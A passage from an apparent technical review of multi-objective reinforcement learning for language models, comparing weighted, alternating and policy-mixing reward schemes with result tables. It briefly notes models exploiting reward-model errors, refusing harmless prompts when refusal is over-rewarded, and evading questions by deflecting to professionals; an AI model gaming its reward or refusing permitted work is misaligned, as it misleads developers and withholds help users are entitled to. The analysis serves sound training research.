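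Some answers evade a question without refusing outright. Wang and colleagues noticed that heavily trained models gave similar responses to different questions, so they used topic modelling to find recurring themes in the responses. The main theme was advice to talk to a professional. They picked words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police" from that theme's 50 most frequent words and counted the responses that contained them.

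| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The combined reward rises while one score falls | Gains on other scores make up for the loss too easily | More weight on the falling score, or a soft minimum |
| All training scores rise while independent evaluators' scores fall | The model is exploiting errors in the reward models | A stronger KL penalty, an earlier checkpoint or better reward models |
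| Averages rise while fewer responses pass on every quality | The model gives lopsided responses | A soft minimum or log-sigmoid sum |
| Safety and refusals of harmless prompts rise together | Refusing earns too much | More harmless prompts, or credit for safe help |
| No score moves much | Responses tie on reward, or the KL penalty is too strong | Checking how many groups have equal rewards, then a weaker penalty |

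### Alternating between rewards

If no rule passes these tests, a developer can train on one group of criteria at a time, as Lan and colleagues do, instead of combining the main rewards at each step. They use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by experts, and keep 1,000 conversations for evaluation. The criteria fall into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the training data, the reward is the weighted share of criteria in one class that a response meets, as graded by Qwen3-32B. The next pass uses another class.

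| Model | Score, weighted average | Score, alternating | Seconds per step, weighted average | Seconds per step, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

Alternating scored higher at every model size, and with Llama and Mistral models and two other training algorithms. Training steps took about half as long because the grader had fewer criteria to read. The scores are averages over five runs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the paper gives the standard error as both 0.18 and 1.67 points. If the higher figure is correct, alternating's lead of 2.6 points would be much less certain.

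Lan and colleagues explain the gain by the variance of the reward. If M equally weighted classes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With five classes, a variance of 0.18 and a correlation of 0.45, this gives 0.10. They also measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. They argue that the lower variance makes good responses harder to tell from mediocre ones.

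This argument has a gap because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so halving every reward would cut the variance by three quarters without changing the advantages. High variance also doesn't necessarily mean more information. A class with a single yes-or-no criterion can have a variance of up to 0.25 because every response scores 0 or 1.

Another explanation is that GRPO normalises each class separately when training alternates, much as GDPO does within a single step. Lan and colleagues didn't compare alternating with GDPO, so we can't tell from their results whether this is right. Training on the weighted average also seems to have worked poorly, since the alternating models did better on the overall score that it was meant to raise.

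The order of the classes affects the result, so Lan and colleagues developed a search that tries all five classes on part of the data before each pass and continues with the best one. On Qwen3-4B, fixed random orders averaged 0.712, while the search reached 0.738 with 20% of the data and 0.746 with 30%. At 30%, training takes about 2.5 times as much computing but only 1.3 times as long, because the five trials run in parallel. The search used each class three times in 15 passes, so the gain came from the order alone. If the search chose classes by their scores on the evaluation conversations, its reported scores are somewhat too high.

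Alternating between helpfulness and safety risks making the model less safe during the helpfulness stages, when only the KL penalty discourages this. Lan and colleagues used a very weak penalty of 0.001 and didn't test safety against helpfulness. The final balance also depends on the order and length of the stages, which are harder to interpret than weights. *Focal Reward* (2026) addresses the same imbalance between criteria without alternating, by reducing the weight on criteria that responses already meet and increasing it on those with room to improve.

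### Combining policies instead of rewards

PRISM, the method proposed in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to fail on any of them. All of them share one language model, and a short learned prefix tells the model which policy to follow. To generate each token, PRISM combines their raw token scores:

α₁z₁ + … + α_K z_K − κz₋.

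Here z₁ to z_K come from the positive policies and z₋ comes from the negative one. The developer chooses the weights α and κ so that the sum of the α's minus κ equals 1. In one test the α's were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, and κ was 0.05.

PRISM avoids less of the combining problem than its title suggests. As shown earlier, mixing policies in this way gives the ideal policy for a weighted sum of their rewards. PRISM's derivation starts from that weighted sum and subtracts κ times a penalty for failing on any reward. With κ at 0.05, the penalty is small, so a high score on one quality can still make up for a low score on another. The negative policy also learns from a combined reward, based on the geometric mean of the sigmoids of the separate advantages. Unlike training one policy on a weighted sum, PRISM trains a separate policy for each reward and lets the developer change the weights afterwards.

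On science questions, PRISM had the best overall score for all three models. This score averages the rates of correct format, correct answers, and both at once over two test sets. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of PRISM's published averages doesn't match the three rates it should average, so the last column uses a corrected figure.

| Model | Best other method | PRISM, published | PRISM, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
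| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

PRISM's lead is large only on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, and most of it comes from format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, PRISM's format rate was 81%, compared with 26% for GDPO, while its accuracy was 33%, compared with 28%.

The helpfulness and safety test is closer to this report's subject because the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on two learned scores. The table averages the trained models' scores for usefulness and harmlessness.

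| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum of rewards | 3.26 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
| GRPO, product of rewards | 3.25 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
| GDPO | 3.20 | 3.53 | 5.56 |
| PRISM | 3.41 | 3.65 | 5.61 |

PRISM was slightly ahead on both qualities in all three datasets. But the evaluation apparently used the same reward models as the training, and the results don't control for KL divergence. The sum and the product gave almost identical results, which might mean that the choice of rule hardly matters or that training barely changed the model. The starting model's score would settle this, but the results don't include it.

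Changing the weights after training can greatly change individual responses. When a user asked for two cinema tickets, the model bought them when most of the weight was on correctness, but looked up showtimes instead when most of it was on format or length. A developer who makes a safety weight adjustable in this way would need to limit who can lower it.

The extra policies add little delay because the model processes them in parallel. A response took 2.01 seconds with one policy and 2.12 seconds with PRISM's four policies for three rewards. Computation still grows with the number of policies, so a busy server would probably slow down more. The team has tested PRISM with at most three rewards and models of up to 3 billion parameters. The team also sets the merge weights by hand, so a developer using PRISM still has to find out how much helpfulness people would give up for safety.
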